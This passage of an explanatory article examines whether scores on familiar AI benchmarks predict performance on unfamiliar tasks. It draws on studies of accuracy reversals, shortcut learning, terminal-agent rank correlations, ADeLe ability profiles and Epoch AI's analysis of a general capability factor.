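Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. In one, models had to detect tumours in images of tissue from breast-cancer patients. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently, and the new images came from a hospital that was not in the training data. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on the new one. The Hanabi agents likewise scored almost the same in self-play but very differently with unfamiliar partners.

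Teney and colleagues retrained the last layer of ten networks on the same tissue images, for between one and ten passes through the training set. For nearly all of the networks, more passes slightly raised accuracy on the familiar hospitals and lowered it on the new one. To see a wider range of behaviour, they trained another 24,000 models with a method that pushes copies of a model to rely on different features. Across these models, as accuracy on the familiar hospitals increased, accuracy on the new one first rose, then fell.

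A shortcut can cause this reversal. Suppose a model has to tell cows from camels, and 95% of its training photos show cows on grass or camels on sand. A model that looks only at the animal's shape gets 90% right anywhere. One that looks only at the background gets 95% right on similar photos, but 5% on new photos in which the backgrounds are mostly swapped. Now take a model that goes by the background in a fifth of photos and by shape in the rest:

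familiar accuracy = 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 95% = 91%

new accuracy = 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 5% = 73%

It has gained one point on the familiar test and lost 17 on the new one. A developer who keeps the version with the highest score on the familiar test will always choose the one that relies more on the shortcut.

*Accuracy on the wrong line*, by Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), adds that accuracy on familiar tests and accuracy on new ones can become negatively correlated when the training data contains errors and has many irrelevant features.

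Teney and colleagues found reversals to some extent in four of five further datasets. They chose datasets that researchers already use to study failures on unfamiliar data, so four in five is probably not the rate for datasets in general. They argue that earlier studies missed reversals by comparing too narrow a range of models. When they limited their own results to models with ten passes of training and plotted all ten networks together, the downward trend disappeared. The direction of the relation also seems to depend on how much the new test differs from the old one. In language tasks that other researchers had studied, Teney and colleagues noticed a positive relation where the difference was mild and a negative one where it was severe.

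Developers should test several versions of a model on unfamiliar situations before discarding all but the one with the best score on familiar tests.

### Language models and agents

The two main image studies are several years old, and most of their models learned one narrow task from one set of labelled pictures. Language models train on far more varied material, so shortcuts that work on only one dataset might be less of a danger. That variety also makes it harder to test whether results on familiar tests predict results on new ones, because nobody can be sure what is unfamiliar to the model.

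*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) reports that two language models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B-Instruct, both got 100% on artificial tasks in their familiar form. When the tasks combined familiar steps in new ways, LLaMA3-8B got 8.52% exactly right and Qwen3-14B-Instruct got 0.01%. Neither got any right on tasks that differed more. Two models are too few to show a trend, but this is a clear example of models failing on new tasks after perfect scores on familiar ones. Because those perfect scores were identical, they also couldn't show which model would do better on the new combinations.

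There seems to be no study of agents on the scale of Miller's, but Singh and colleagues published results for seven terminal agents that allow a small test. A rank correlation is 1 if two tests put the agents in the same order, 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Calculated from their results, the rank correlation between the original tasks and the ones with a broken assumption is 0.79 for Endless Terminals, 1.00 for TB-Lite and 0.89 for Terminal-Bench 2. The original scores therefore predicted the agents' order on the changed tasks well, even though every agent did worse on them.

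This supports ordinary scores, but the seven agents differ enormously in strength. Among the top four on the original Endless Terminals tasks, the rank correlation for that collection is zero. This could easily be chance, since there are only four agents and three of them were practically tied on the changed tasks. But a buyer usually chooses among the strongest agents, and a correlation that depends on including weak ones doesn't help much with that choice.

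### Ability profiles

An average also doesn't show which tasks a model can do. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) try to forecast success on individual questions by comparing what each question requires with what a model can do.

First, GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks on 18 scales, each running from 0 to 5 or more, following written descriptions of each level. Eleven scales cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and the other two measure how uncommon the question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. On a sample of questions, GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people.

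The researchers then gave the questions to 15 language models. For each model and scale, they plotted the success rate at each level of demand, using only questions on which no other demand was higher. They fitted a curve to each plot and defined the model's ability on that scale as the level at which the curve passes 50%. A model's profile is the set of its 18 abilities.

A model's ability score depends less than its average score on which questions are chosen. In an example from Zhou and colleagues' 2025 preprint, Llama-3.1-405B correctly answered 62% of about 3,800 questions that mainly tested knowledge of natural science, and its ability score for that knowledge was 4.3. If an evaluator repeated the 699 hardest questions 500 times, the average would fall below 40%, but the ability score would still be 4.3 because the success rate at each difficulty level would be the same.

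Profiles can also explain why one model gets very different scores on tests that sound alike. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 got 90.5% on GSM8K, which contains school maths problems, and 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard, which contains competition problems. Its abilities in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning were between 4.2 and 4.5. A typical GSM8K problem demands levels of 2, 1 and 0 on those scales, while a typical OlymMATH Hard problem demands about 4 and sometimes 5.

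Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each model. It uses a question's 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess to estimate the model's chance of success. They graded the predictors by AUROC, which is the probability that a predictor gives a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen question it got wrong. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect predictor scores 1.

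The table compares this method with two others that work from a question's text. One is a language model fine-tuned to predict success, and the other uses word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers. The figures are averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

| What the predictor had not seen | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned language model | Word embeddings |
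|---|---|---|---|
| Individual questions | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.805 |
| Whole tasks | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.740 |
| Whole benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.692 | 0.480 |

The demand ratings had no advantage over the fine-tuned model on familiar tasks, but they predicted results better on unfamiliar ones. Using a model's average accuracy as the forecast would score 0.5 in every row, because the forecast would be the same for every question. Even forecasts that score 0.747 could help a company that wants to send its hardest requests to a person.

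In an article about the ADeLe method, Microsoft claims about 88% accuracy in forecasting how GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B will do on new tasks. This looks like a loose reading of the forecasts' AUROC scores on familiar tasks, which were 0.88 and 0.87. On unseen tasks the scores were 0.85 and 0.84, and an AUROC of 0.85 doesn't mean that 85% of the forecasts are right.

Forecasts are most needed for the strongest models, but on unseen benchmarks they got much worse for OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15 models. The AUROC for o1 fell from 0.853 to 0.710, while GPT-4o's fell only from 0.882 to 0.826. Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline to gaps in the range of questions, including a shortage of very hard ones. If that is right, more varied and difficult questions would help. But o1 is now an old model, and questions it rarely got wrong would be even less useful for forecasting how its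 successors perform.

Agents pose a further problem because the ratings in the study describe written questions. AGNI, the pipeline behind the terminal tests, changes a task's environment but not its instruction. Rating only the instructions would give the original and changed versions the same ratings, and therefore the same forecasts. To forecast the drop in success, an evaluator would also have to rate the environment, and could rate only the features that someone has noticed. Zhou and colleagues tested only language models on text, and say that other kinds of AI system would need additional scales.

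### One general ability?

Any good test would help predict results on all the others if a single underlying ability drove performance on every test, and there is some evidence that one does. Epoch AI compared model rankings on pairs of benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. These correlations are part of the reason Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into one index of general capability.

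Epoch AI itself warns that some pairs of benchmarks behind these correlations have only five models in common. It also warns that release dates affect the correlations, because models released several years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. A benchmark that covers models from 2019 to 2025 will therefore tend to agree with others of similar range, even if the newest models rank differently on each.

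Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* asks how much of the variation in scores one number can capture. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. The first such sum accounted for about half of it, with positive weights on the benchmarks that mattered most. That is similar to the result for people. According to Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, a general factor accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation in human scores on tests of mental ability. (The figure for AI models may be somewhat inflated, since Epoch AI filled in missing scores from those of similar models.)

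The second component, which was only borderline significant, separates agent tasks from other work. Its largest positive weights are on benchmarks in which a model uses a computer, does office work or plays the factory-building game *Factorio*. It has negative weights on understanding video and on very hard maths. Several of Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on it and GPT-5 scored lowest, which is why it is called "Claudiness". A model's strength in maths is therefore an imperfect guide to how well it will do as an agent.

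Epoch AI describes two possible reasons for the general factor. In a "deep" world, there is one ability, and improving it makes a model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmarks would be highly correlated in both worlds. In the deep world, a better general score would also suggest better performance in situations that no developer trained for, while in the contingent world it would be nearly irrelevant to them.

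Epoch AI takes the second component as a little evidence for the contingent world. It suggests a better test would be to check whether a benchmark of something unusual that hasn't leaked into training data correlates with the general factor. Witness comes fairly close to this as a check on ARC-AGI-3. The four models tested on both ranked in the same order over the full games, but the newer ones improved much less on Witness. This is what one might expect if the truth lies between the two worlds.

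The ADeLe Team, which made the ability profiles, doubts that this kind of analysis can reveal the structure of AI abilities at all. Different studies have found one, two or three factors in language models. The team says the results differ because the sets of benchmarks are narrow and new models keep arriving, whereas the structure of human abilities is stable. The team has a rival method to promote, but its objection is sound. An ability that every model in the study has, or that every model lacks, creates no differences between them, so it can't show up as a factor.

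### Weaknesses that a correlation can't reveal

The same objection applies to using correlated scores to draw conclusions about rare failures. Suppose 100 agents score between 60% and 99% on a familiar test, and all of them fail whenever a tool returns corrupted data. A new test is like the familiar one except that 1% of its cases involve corrupted data. Each agent's new score is then 0.99 times its familiar score, so the correlation between the two tests is exactly 1, even though every agent fails on corrupted data.

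Even without a shared weakness, forecasts based on a correlation of the size that Epoch AI found can be far off. The square of 0.73 is about 0.53, so a model's rank on one benchmark accounts for just over half of the variation in its rank on another. The typical error of a forecast based on the first rank is √(1 − 0.53), or roughly 68%, of the error from guessing the middle rank every time. These figures are for whole benchmarks, which average over many kinds of case, so forecasts for a single kind may be less accurate.

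A single model's performance can vary greatly between tasks. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) tested language models on prediction tasks from many datasets without first training them on the data. GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B both had an AUROC above 0.9 on some tasks and performed at or below chance on others. Results also varied widely between tasks that used the same dataset. A good average score on such tasks would not guarantee any minimum score on the next one.

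Familiar tests are even less reliable predictors when an opponent chooses the new situations. Nobody picked the images in the new test sets of *Accuracy on the Line* to defeat a particular model. Mania and Sra's explanation still holds if a weaker model occasionally succeeds where a stronger one fails, because a few such cases barely affect an average. But an opponent can seek out those cases, as human players do when they lure KataGo into building a ring.
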